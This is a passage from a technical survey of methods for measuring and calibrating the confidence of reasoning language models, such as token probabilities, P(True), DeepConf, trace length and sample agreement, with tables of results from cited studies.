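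The method also changes which scale works best. After CalibSFT and RLCR, average ECE on mathematics fell as the scale became finer, from 0.159 with three words to 0.141 with the digits 0 to 9, 0.121 with probabilities in steps of 0.05 and 0.086 in steps of 0.01. Yoon and colleagues got their best calibration from broad labels, and Dai and Wang from 21 steps, but neither group trained the models to use the scale. Finer scales may become useful only once a model has learned to use them. On the non-mathematical questions, finer scales did not consistently lower ECE, and the ten digits gave the lowest value, 0.167.

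An untrained model leaves another way round the round numbers, if the researcher can see token probabilities. With a scale from 0 to 9, the model writes its confidence as a single digit, and before it does so it assigns a probability p(d) to each of the ten digits. The researcher can ignore the digit that the model writes and take the weighted average:

c = Σ_d p(d) × d/9, for d = 0 to 9

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to 9, 25% to 8 and 15% to 5. It will most likely write 9, which counts as a confidence of 1, but the probability-weighted average on the same scale is 0.91. For another question it might give 98% to 9 and 2% to 8. It will most likely write 9 again, but the average is 0.998. The average can therefore differ between two answers with the same stated confidence, and it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

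Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improves calibration when confidence is computed from internal token probabilities instead of the written number. But token probabilities aren't available through every interface, so this method loses the main practical advantage of stated confidence. Its result also depends on how the model distributes probability across the possible numbers. In two open-weight models, Dai and Wang found that multiples of five held 92% to 94% of the probability among the five most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale, so averaging those tokens mostly mixes the usual round numbers. In Wang and colleagues' training runs without CalibSFT, the entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low throughout, and when nearly all the probability is on one value, the average barely differs from the number the model writes.

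## Reading the model's token probabilities

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can use them to measure its confidence without asking the model how sure it is. This takes one run and no extra prompt. The resulting score can be any value between 0 and 1, whereas stated confidence clusters on a few round numbers. Yaldiz and colleagues prefer this method for systems that must decide quickly, such as content filters, because it takes little computation. They note that anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read the probabilities directly.

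The simplest measure is answer-token confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. If the answer spans several tokens, researchers multiply their probabilities, or average the logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. This measure has a serious defect for models that write a reasoning trace first.

### The answer token after a finished trace

Yaldiz and colleagues measured how much the answer token's probability varies in three sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, a set of prompts that the model must label "Safe" or "Unsafe". For each question they sampled 64 outputs and counted those in which this probability was above 0.99.

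In a second experiment, they took questions the model had answered with a confidence close to 1 and replaced its reasoning with a trace it had written for a different question in the same dataset. The borrowed trace always led to a different label. They then let the model decide again and counted how often it switched to the borrowed trace's label.

| Model | Above 0.99, CommonsenseQA | Above 0.99, OpenAI Moderation | Switched, CommonsenseQA | Switched, OpenAI Moderation |
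|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.62% | 99.80% | 92.15% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.93% | 94.62% | 96.88% | 92.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.85% | 97.16% | 99.42% | 96.85% |

Nearly all the sampled outputs had probabilities above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. When probabilities are this close to 1, ECE roughly equals the model's error rate. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA imply an average confidence of about 97%.

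Swapping the traces changed at least 92% of decisions, and the new answer token again had a probability very close to 1. A swapped trace contains no evidence about the current question, so the probability should have dropped if it measured how well the answer fits the question. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that generating this token is an extraction step that copies the trace's verdict. The token's probability shows how clearly the trace points to a label.

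Yaldiz and colleagues show the confidence distribution only for decisions that switched, so we don't know how the remaining cases (up to 8%) behave. They also inserted traces that had already led to a definite decision, so their result doesn't show whether the probability would fall after a trace that ends undecided.

*The Cost of Reasoning* comes closer to answering that, for models that process images and text. Its main test uses 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs whose answers require outside knowledge. The researchers masked every exact mention of the predicted answer in the trace, kept the answer itself fixed, and recomputed its probability. They scored these probabilities with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how fast the error rate falls as answers are discarded in order from least to most confident. A PRR of 1 means the ordering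 is perfect, and 0 means it is random.

With the trace intact, the PRR of the answer's probability was 0.141. Masking the answer in the trace raised it to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for the same model without a trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the saturation on these questions therefore comes from the answer already appearing in the trace.

On MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, the same treatment raised PRR only from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 obtained without a trace. A mathematical derivation can determine the answer without stating it, so deleting the explicit mentions leaves the model mostly committed to that answer. Random masking lowered PRR to −0.032, probably because it destroyed steps of the calculation.

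Two smaller tests in the same study show how the commitment builds up. The first measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each point in the trace. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. In the second, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista questions, then reasoned and answered again several times with all the earlier text still in view. The log-probabilities of its first answers were clearly below zero. After one more round they were nearly zero, a probability of nearly 1, although the model was not becoming more accurate. If a user tells a model to think again, the probability of the second answer therefore mostly shows that the model agrees with its earlier text.

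### Asking for a verdict: P(True)

A different token may be more informative. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose work *The Cost of Reasoning* builds on, showed the model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being correct, which they called P(True). Like stated confidence, this method has the model judge its own answer, but, as with the average over digit tokens, the researcher reads a probability instead of a written number. It needs a second, short run and access to token probabilities.

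*The Cost of Reasoning* uses a close variant. The model sees the image, the question and its own answer, and must reply "yes" or "no" to a question about whether the answer is correct. The score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" removes any probability that the model gives to other words. If it gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and 0.2 to everything else, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

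The table uses PRR to compare this score with the probability of the answer tokens. The first two columns of figures come from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, first without a trace and then when prompted to think step by step. The third comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason.

| Dataset and score | No trace | Prompted reasoning | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, answer tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
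| MathVista, yes/no | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| OK-VQA, answer tokens | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| OK-VQA, yes/no | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level exam questions), answer tokens | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MMMU-Pro, yes/no | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds), answer tokens | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, yes/no | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |

Without a reasoning trace, the answer-token score ranked right and wrong answers about as well as the yes/no score did. With prompted reasoning, the answer-token score got much worse on all four datasets, and the yes/no score was better on each of them. But the yes/no score also lost more than half of its PRR on Oxford-IIIT Pet under prompted reasoning, and on MMMU-Pro the thinking model's yes/no score was much worse than its answer-token score.

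The MMMU-Pro result for the thinking model also shows that saturation doesn't always destroy the ranking. If the model is right 57% of the time, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.995 are useless as estimates of accuracy, but the small difference between them can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Yaldiz and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell how well their models' probabilities do this.

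The yes/no score is not clearly better calibrated than the answer tokens. Across the five models and four datasets, its ECE under reasoning was lower in 9 of 20 settings. The prompt may be one reason, because in the reasoning condition the model explains whether it is confident before writing "yes" or "no". This second trace can commit the model to a verdict just as the first trace committed it to an answer, so P(True) may have the same defect as the answer-token probabilities, which it is meant to avoid.

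### Repairing the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues obtained well-calibrated answer tokens by supervised fine-tuning of each model on 500 labelled examples. ECE on the test sets fell to between 3.5 and 11.9 points, and calibration also improved on two datasets that they had not trained on. But these models output the label immediately, without a trace, so there is no sum over possible traces and all the uncertainty has to appear in the one token. The result therefore doesn't show how to read the confidence of a model that reasons first. The fine-tuned models were also about 3 points less accurate on average than the models that they trained by reinforcement learning to reason and then answer.

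Reinforcement learning left the answer token's probability saturated. Yaldiz and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one for stated confidence. Training can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in the model's samples, and almost none of those samples had a moderate answer-token probability.

Their remedy treats the answer token separately, while all the other tokens receive the usual reinforcement-learning update. The training target for the answer token gives the chosen option a probability of 1 if the answer was right, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it was wrong. The even spread keeps the chosen option from becoming less likely than the other options. If that happened, the model would write an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

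Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the remedy lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 3.1 to 8.4 points, and cost at most 2.7 points of accuracy. It beat supervised fine-tuning on ECE in only three of the 12. Part of the remaining overconfidence follows from the training target itself. Suppose that the model cannot tell apart a group of traces, of which a share p lead to the right answer. The average target for the chosen option is then

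p + (1 − p) / K

where K is the number of options. With two options and p = 0.8, the training pushes the probability towards 0.9. A target of p for the chosen option would avoid this, but it requires an estimate of p for each trace.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, estimate the probability of the answer across all traces from a single trace, without changing the model. Their method starts at the answer and uses the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, to find the tokens that influenced the answer most. It repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the question, then keeps a chain of at most ten tokens, those most similar to the answer. It replaces one token in the chain at a time with alternatives whose probability is above 0.01, and adds up the joint probabilities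 of the answer and each resulting chain. The method uses about seven chains per answer on average.

This gives a number between 0 and 1 that can fall well below the saturated value, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.90. Li and colleagues report better calibration than other methods that use similar amounts of computation, on nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. But changing single tokens in a finished trace tests only small variations of that trace, so it would not reveal that half of the model's attempts would have used a different method and reached a different answer. The problems they tested also needed traces of hundreds of tokens, not thousands.

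### Scoring the whole trace

If the answer token only repeats the conclusion the trace has already reached, the model's uncertainty might show up in the probabilities of earlier tokens. Trace-wide scores use these probabilities, either by averaging them or by taking the least confident part of the trace. The best-known method of this kind is DeepConf, which *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for choosing among many attempts at the same problem.

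DeepConf first gives every position t in the trace a token confidence:

C_t = −(1/k) × Σ_j log P_t(j), for j = 1 to k

Here P_t(1) to P_t(k) are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at that position. A higher score means more confidence, although negative log-probabilities usually measure surprise, because the average includes the runners-up. When one token has nearly all the probability, the runners-up have very negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into a high score. With k = 2, an even split of 0.5 and 0.5 gives C = 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 gives C = 2.31. The score depends on the shape of the distribution, not on which token the model drew.

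In the second step, DeepConf uses a sliding window to average the confidence of the previous 2,048 tokens at each position. The trace's score is the lowest of these averages, or the mean of the lowest 10% of them. A third variant, tail confidence, averages only the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues chose local averages because thousands of high-confidence tokens can mask a short breakdown in the reasoning when the mean is taken over the entire trace. They observed that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and that these low-confidence stretches often precede errors.

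None of these scores is a probability, so computing ECE requires first fitting a conversion from scores to probabilities on questions with known answers. Fu and colleagues don't need this conversion because they use the scores only to compare traces. They sample 512 traces per problem, keep the 10% or 90% with the highest scores, and take a vote weighted by score. The table shows their accuracy with tail confidence and the 10% filter on two mathematics competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

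| Model and benchmark | One trace | Majority vote of 512 | Vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

DeepSeek-8B made large gains, but Qwen3-32B gained nothing and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4 points on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to wrong traces that the model writes with high confidence, which they call a key limitation. Each figure is an average over 64 random draws from a pool of 4,096 traces per problem. Averaging reduces the effect of which traces were drawn, but the results still depend on which problems were chosen. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to about one problem.

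DeepConf can also stop a trace early. It uses 16 complete traces for a problem to set a threshold, then ends any later trace whose window average falls below it. With the strict setting, this used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote of 512 complete traces, mostly at similar or better accuracy. Some of the saving is unrelated to token probabilities, because DeepConf also stops sampling once 95% of the vote weight agrees on an answer, and the baseline does not.

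### What the weakest window measures

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested whether the DeepConf score contains more information than the length of the trace. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K, with 16 traces for each problem. To remove differences in difficulty between problems, Mallappa computed AUROC among traces for the same problem, then averaged over problems. The average includes only problems with both right and wrong answers, which left 31 from MATH-500 and 96 from GSM8K.

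Mallappa computed a second AUROC after subtracting from each score the value that a fitted line predicted from the logarithm of the trace's length.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MATH-500, length removed | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 | – | – |
| Lowest window average (DeepConf) | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Learned detector of fast and slow fluctuations | 0.566 | 0.644 | 0.509 | 0.601 |

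Choosing the shortest trace beat DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and matched it on GSM8K. After the effect of length was removed, the DeepConf score did no better than chance on either dataset.

Longer traces tend to score lower partly because the score is the lowest window average, and a longer trace has more windows that could dip. Suppose each window average has a 10% chance of falling below some level at random. A trace with room for one window then has a 10% chance of a low score, and a trace with room for three separate windows has a 27% chance.

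Averaging over 2,048 tokens does not prevent this. Mallappa found that most of the variation consists of slow drifts over hundreds or thousands of tokens, which a long average preserves. If the token confidences fluctuated independently, the average would vary about 45 times less (the square root of 2,048) than a single token's confidence, and its minimum would barely move.

An experiment within single traces confirms the mechanism. As the examined portion of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same token confidences, which removes the slow drifts, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same mix of slow and fast variation but random timing, the lowest window average fell by 1.10, so drift alone can produce a decline at least as large as the one observed.

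Subtracting the effect of length, as in the "length removed" columns, may also remove real doubt, because a model that struggles may both write more and be less sure. The artificial signals contain no struggle, yet their minimum still falls as the trace gets longer, so length alone can lower the minimum. Some of the removed signal may still have been genuine. The interval for MATH-500 with length removed runs from 0.372 to 0.607, which leaves room for a modest effect.

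The audit also applied DeepConf to much shorter traces than Fu and colleagues intended it for. Of the traces with an answer, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, and for these the score is just the average token confidence. Mallappa notes that the results don't show that filtering fails for larger models on harder problems. But Fu and colleagues' main comparison includes no ranking by length, so part of their gain could come from a preference for shorter traces. In Mallappa's audit, no score consistently improved the vote, though there was little room for improvement because a majority of the 16 traces was already right on most of the problems with mixed answers.

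Stopping traces early was no better than sampling fewer of them, which is the simplest way to save tokens. On MATH-500, with half the full number of tokens, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule based on token confidence.

### Claims of a signal beyond length

A few months earlier, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) had argued that fixed summaries such as the lowest window miss much of the information in the sequence of token confidences. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace ends in the right answer from the confidences of up to its last 2,048 tokens. The network is given neither the question nor the text of the trace. The traces came from the same 1.5B model that Mallappa used, with 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions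 from each of three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They trained on 600 questions per benchmark and tested on 300 others.

NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than tail confidence at every input length tested, and it improved with longer inputs. When the input was limited to a 64-token window, windows near the end of the trace were generally the most informative. Voting weighted by NeuralConf was 94.1% accurate on GSM8K, 94.9% on MATH and 82.4% on MMLU, compared with 93.3%, 94.7% and 81.7% for plain majority voting. On 300 test questions, these gains amount to about two, one and two more correct answers.

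Liu and colleagues don't compare their results with a ranking by length either, and their network may be able to use length. They pad shorter traces with zeros and mark which positions are real, so the network could learn to tell short traces from long ones. On GSM8K, where most of Mallappa's traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, this cue would be available for most traces. It could explain the improvement with longer inputs. Their AUROC also appears to compare traces across different questions, so a network can score well by recognising easy questions, which Mallappa's within-problem version prevents. The results with 64-token windows are harder to attribute to length, since the windows are the same size for every trace.

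Mallappa's data contain a weak signal of this kind too. In wrong traces, confidence fluctuated slightly more rapidly from one token to the next. A score based only on that fluctuation kept an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after length was removed, and the learned detector kept 0.60 on GSM8K. The signal was too small to improve the vote. The sequence of token confidences probably contains some information about correctness, but nobody has yet shown that there is enough to be useful once length is accounted for.

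Selecting traces by high trace-wide confidence can also favor worse reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine models on six benchmarks and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning, converting the grades to a 0 to 100 scale. Narrowing the selection from the most confident half of traces to the most confident tenth raised the average grade from 85.7 to 88.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but lowered it from 81.5 to 69.7 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

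Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces were right 79.3% of the time, the highest share of any model, but they often contained degenerate text around the correct answer. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can receive high token probabilities even without good reasoning. This is tolerable if the confidence number only needs to predict correctness, but it is a problem if someone reads high trace-wide confidence as a sign of sound work.

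### Trace length as a reading of its own

Trace length did so well as a baseline that it could itself be used as a confidence measure. In Mallappa's data, a correct trace was shorter than a wrong trace for the same MATH-500 problem about 72% of the time, and the audit cites earlier work that also found shorter traces more often correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure it tested, even among equally correct answers. It cites Devic and colleagues (2025), who proposed trace length as an uncertainty signal for text-only models.

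Trace length is the easiest confidence measure to obtain. It requires only a token count, not token probabilities or the text of the trace, and OpenAI provides that count even for models whose reasoning it hides.

A token count has to be converted into a probability before it can serve as a confidence score, and no single conversion works for every task. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged 128 tokens when identifying an animal's breed and 1,373 on MathVista problems, so a 500-token trace is long for the first task and short for the second. To convert length into a probability, a researcher has to collect answers of known correctness from the same model on similar questions, group them by length, and use each group's accuracy as the confidence. This has to be redone whenever the model, the task or the allowed thinking time changes.

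Mallappa's figure of 72% also comes from comparing several attempts at one problem, whereas a user with a single trace must compare it with traces for other questions, where a long trace may only mean that the question takes many steps. Long traces can also be right. When Mallappa simulated cutting off every trace at a fixed length, accuracy fell far below that of every other way of saving tokens, because the cut removed long traces that would have contributed correct answers to the vote.

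Token limits can distort the signal in the opposite direction. In the MATH-500 runs, 17.7% of traces hit the 8,192-token limit before finishing and were counted as wrong. Mallappa excluded these traces from the AUROC because they would have made length look like a better predictor than it is when the model gives an answer.

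## Counting agreement across repeated attempts

Sample agreement can reveal uncertainty that the answer token's probability no longer reflects once a trace is finished, because each attempt starts again from the question and may reason differently. This is why agreement was 0.6 in the earlier ten-trace example, even though every answer token had a probability of 0.99.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared agreement with other signals from the model's own output. The study sampled eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, two Olmo reasoning models, and two Gemma models without long reasoning. With thinking on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and 0.939 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, and 0.805 and 0.830 on four other benchmarks. Althoubi also fitted a linear model that combined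 six signals. For all four reasoning models, it gave answer-token probability a negative weight, so a higher probability lowered the combined score when the other five signals were held fixed.

### From votes to a number

With a majority vote over K attempts, the confidence is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, â:

agreement = (number of attempts that end in â) / K

This share ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, takes account of it. The researcher first groups answers that mean the same thing, for instance with a small language model that checks whether each answer implies the other. If p_c is the share of attempts in group c, the entropy is

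H = −Σ_c p_c × ln p_c

The entropy of the answer groups is 0 when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out. Ten answers that split six to four have an entropy of 0.67. If six agree and the other four are all different, the entropy is 1.23, although the majority share is 0.6 in both cases. By this measure, scattered answers indicate more doubt than a single strong rival. Entropy describes the whole set of answers and isn't a probability, so a researcher must use labelled data to convert it to one before computing ECE.

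Pandey and colleagues used semantic entropy as a baseline for seven reasoning models on three benchmarks. With ten samples per question, its average AUROC was 0.741, against 0.745 for stated confidence from a single run. Semantic entropy was better for deciding which answers to discard, scoring 0.899 against 0.877 on a measure of accuracy among the answers kept. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, however, so grouping answers by meaning could add little.

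### Which answer the label belongs to

A calibration score compares a confidence with a correctness label, and both must refer to the same answer. The majority share measures confidence in the majority answer, so it should be paired with that answer's correctness. Pairing it with the correctness of one sampled answer is an easy mistake, because most test sets already have that label from an ordinary single run.

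Suppose a model has two possible answers to each question, one of them correct. On half the questions its majority share is 0.6, and the majority answer is right 80% of the time. On the other half the share is 0.9, and the majority answer is right 90% of the time. A randomly chosen attempt is right less often than the majority answer, with an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 in the first group.

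| Majority share | Accuracy of the majority answer | Accuracy of one random attempt | Gap, majority label | Gap, single-attempt label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.08 |

The correct label gives an ECE of 0.10, all of it from underconfidence in the first group. The wrong label, which scores a single attempt, gives 0.06 and makes the model look overconfident in both groups. The correct answer can't have a larger share than the most common answer, so a random attempt is never right more often, on average, than the majority share. The single-attempt label can therefore make agreement look overconfident or perfectly calibrated, but not underconfident.

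*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares agreement with two separate labels, whether the majority answer is correct and what share of the samples is correct. For the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. For GPT-4.1-nano on GPQA, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the majority label and 0.12 with the share of correct samples. For GPT-4.1-mini with a step-by-step prompt, the share gave the higher correlation, 0.54 compared with 0.38 for the majority label. The choice of label can therefore make agreement look like a better or worse signal of correctness. Ding treats the majority label as primary because a system that votes returns the majority answer.

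If users see the answer from a single run, its confidence should be the share of other attempts that give the same answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) defines agreement this way and compares it with whether that answer is correct. The count leaves out the original answer, since it always agrees with itself. If an answer's true share is 0.4, including it as one of ten attempts would raise its expected share to 0.46.

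### How noisy the share is

Each further attempt either matches a given answer or doesn't, like a toss of a biased coin. If the true probability of a match is p, the share of matches measured over K attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.7 this is about 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.08 with 32. With ten attempts, the measured share is always a multiple of 0.1. It will be exactly 0.7 only about 27% of the time, and about 30% of the time it will be off by at least 0.2.

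Sampling noise in the measured share can look like miscalibration. Suppose the leading answer has a true share of 0.7 on every question and is right on 70% of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher measures that answer's share from ten attempts and puts each possible value in its own bin, accuracy is about 70% in every bin, but the measured confidence varies around 0.7. The ECE is then 0.11, entirely because of sampling noise. With 32 attempts it falls to about 0.065. Many models and methods in the calibration literature differ by amounts of this size, so a comparison should use the same number of attempts for each.

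*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of the share into two parts. For an answer with correctness z (1 or 0), they are

p(1 − p)/K + (p − z)²

Only the first part shrinks with more attempts. With p = 0.7, the first part is 0.021 after ten attempts, and the second is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

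The formula applies to an answer fixed in advance. The majority answer is chosen because it got the most votes, so its measured share is also biased upwards. If two answers are equally likely, the winner's measured share averages 0.62 with ten attempts and 0.57 with 32, although its true share is 0.5.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues measured how much additional attempts help in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026). They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks, mostly MMLU-Pro subject areas. They report AUROC instead of ECE, partly because the precision of the majority share depends on K. The combined score in the table is the unweighted average of the majority share and the mean stated confidence of the attempts that gave the majority answer.

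| Tasks | Agreement, 2 attempts | Agreement, 5 | Agreement, 8 | Stated confidence, 1 attempt | Combined, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Other STEM | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

With two attempts, the majority share can only be 0.5 or 1, which gives many right and wrong answers the same score. Stated confidence can separate them, which probably explains part of the large gain from combining it with agreement. The combined score from two attempts also beat agreement from eight attempts in all three domains. Agreement from two attempts was otherwise weak, but on AIME it scored 0.826, against 0.672 for stated confidence from two attempts. AIME has only 60 problems, however.

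### Weighting the votes by confidence

A plain vote counts a careful attempt and a careless one equally. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, instead give each attempt i a confidence score c_i, for example its P(True). They turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. The parameter T, tuned on held-out questions, determines how much confidence counts relative to frequency. Suppose three attempts end in B with confidence 0.6 and two end in A with confidence 0.9. With T = 1, B wins with 53% of the weight. With T = 0.1, A wins with 93%. Because these weighted shares depend on T, they no longer estimate how often the model gives an answer, and using them as probabilities requires calibrating them again.

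Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the potential gain from weighting votes with a model that picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 attempts to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten would be enough if right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones. Across four benchmarks and nine models without long reasoning, ten attempts weighted by P(True) matched the accuracy of a plain vote with 18.6 attempts on average, which is 46% fewer attempts. Weighting improved accuracy at ten attempts by only 1.1%, but a plain vote improves so slowly at that point that it needs many more attempts to gain as much.

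The best-calibrated score helped the vote least. A yes-or-no stated confidence had an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling but saved only 10% of the attempts, while P(True) had an ECE of 0.030. This is because a vote compares attempts at the same question. A score that gave 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one would never change a vote, even though it could be perfectly calibrated.

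Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes with a plain vote over eight attempts, using eight models (counting Qwen3's two modes separately) and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement from weighting after correction for multiple tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

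These results conflict less than they seem to. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions, whereas Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500, too few to reliably detect a gain of around 1%. Only five of the 280 tests had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance, but tests with so few changed answers rarely produce small p-values. Half of Althoubi's models reason at length, and they have less room to improve because they already answer most of the problems correctly. The evidence that weighting helps reasoning models is weak.

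### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Voting works if correct attempts reach the same answer and incorrect ones reach different answers. If the model repeats the same mistake across attempts, agreement is high on a wrong answer, and more sampling only gives a more precise estimate of that misleading agreement. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 on GPQA, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.41, the full difference between its average agreement and its accuracy. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to work step by step, had an ECE of 0.22.

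GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but Ding found a similar result in a small additional test on Claude models, which reason internally. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 but an accuracy of 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 63% and a lower ECE (0.24, against 0.35 for Opus). Ding also notes that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

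Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off tests the effect of reasoning more directly, because both modes use the same weights. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model's four wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

| Benchmark and model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
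|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 |

Thinking raised this chance in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, with a median increase of 0.133. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. Thinking also makes a model more accurate, so the two modes get different problems wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode made at least two mistakes. Thinking still raised the chance in all nine combinations with enough such problems, with a median increase of 0.124.

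Agreement was also a slightly worse predictor of correctness with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 when thinking was turned on, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. Del and colleagues likewise found that agreement was a weaker predictor under long reasoning in gpt-oss-20b at matched token budgets.

However, most attempts were wrong on only 13.6% of problems with thinking on, compared with 36.9% with thinking off. The remaining errors are harder to catch by counting votes, but there are far fewer of them. Agreement is still little help in finding errors that every attempt repeats. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on such errors, worse than chance, and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

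Attempts sometimes share an error because of the test's format. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Some of the original agreement evidently came from the model's preference for certain letters. Shuffling the options between attempts, rather than once for all of them, would make this preference show up as disagreement.

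Asking a second company's model is only a partial remedy. Of the 46 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered, there were 14 that both got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14 (71%), whereas Ding estimated that they would do so 38% of the time by chance.

### Temperature, answer matching and cost

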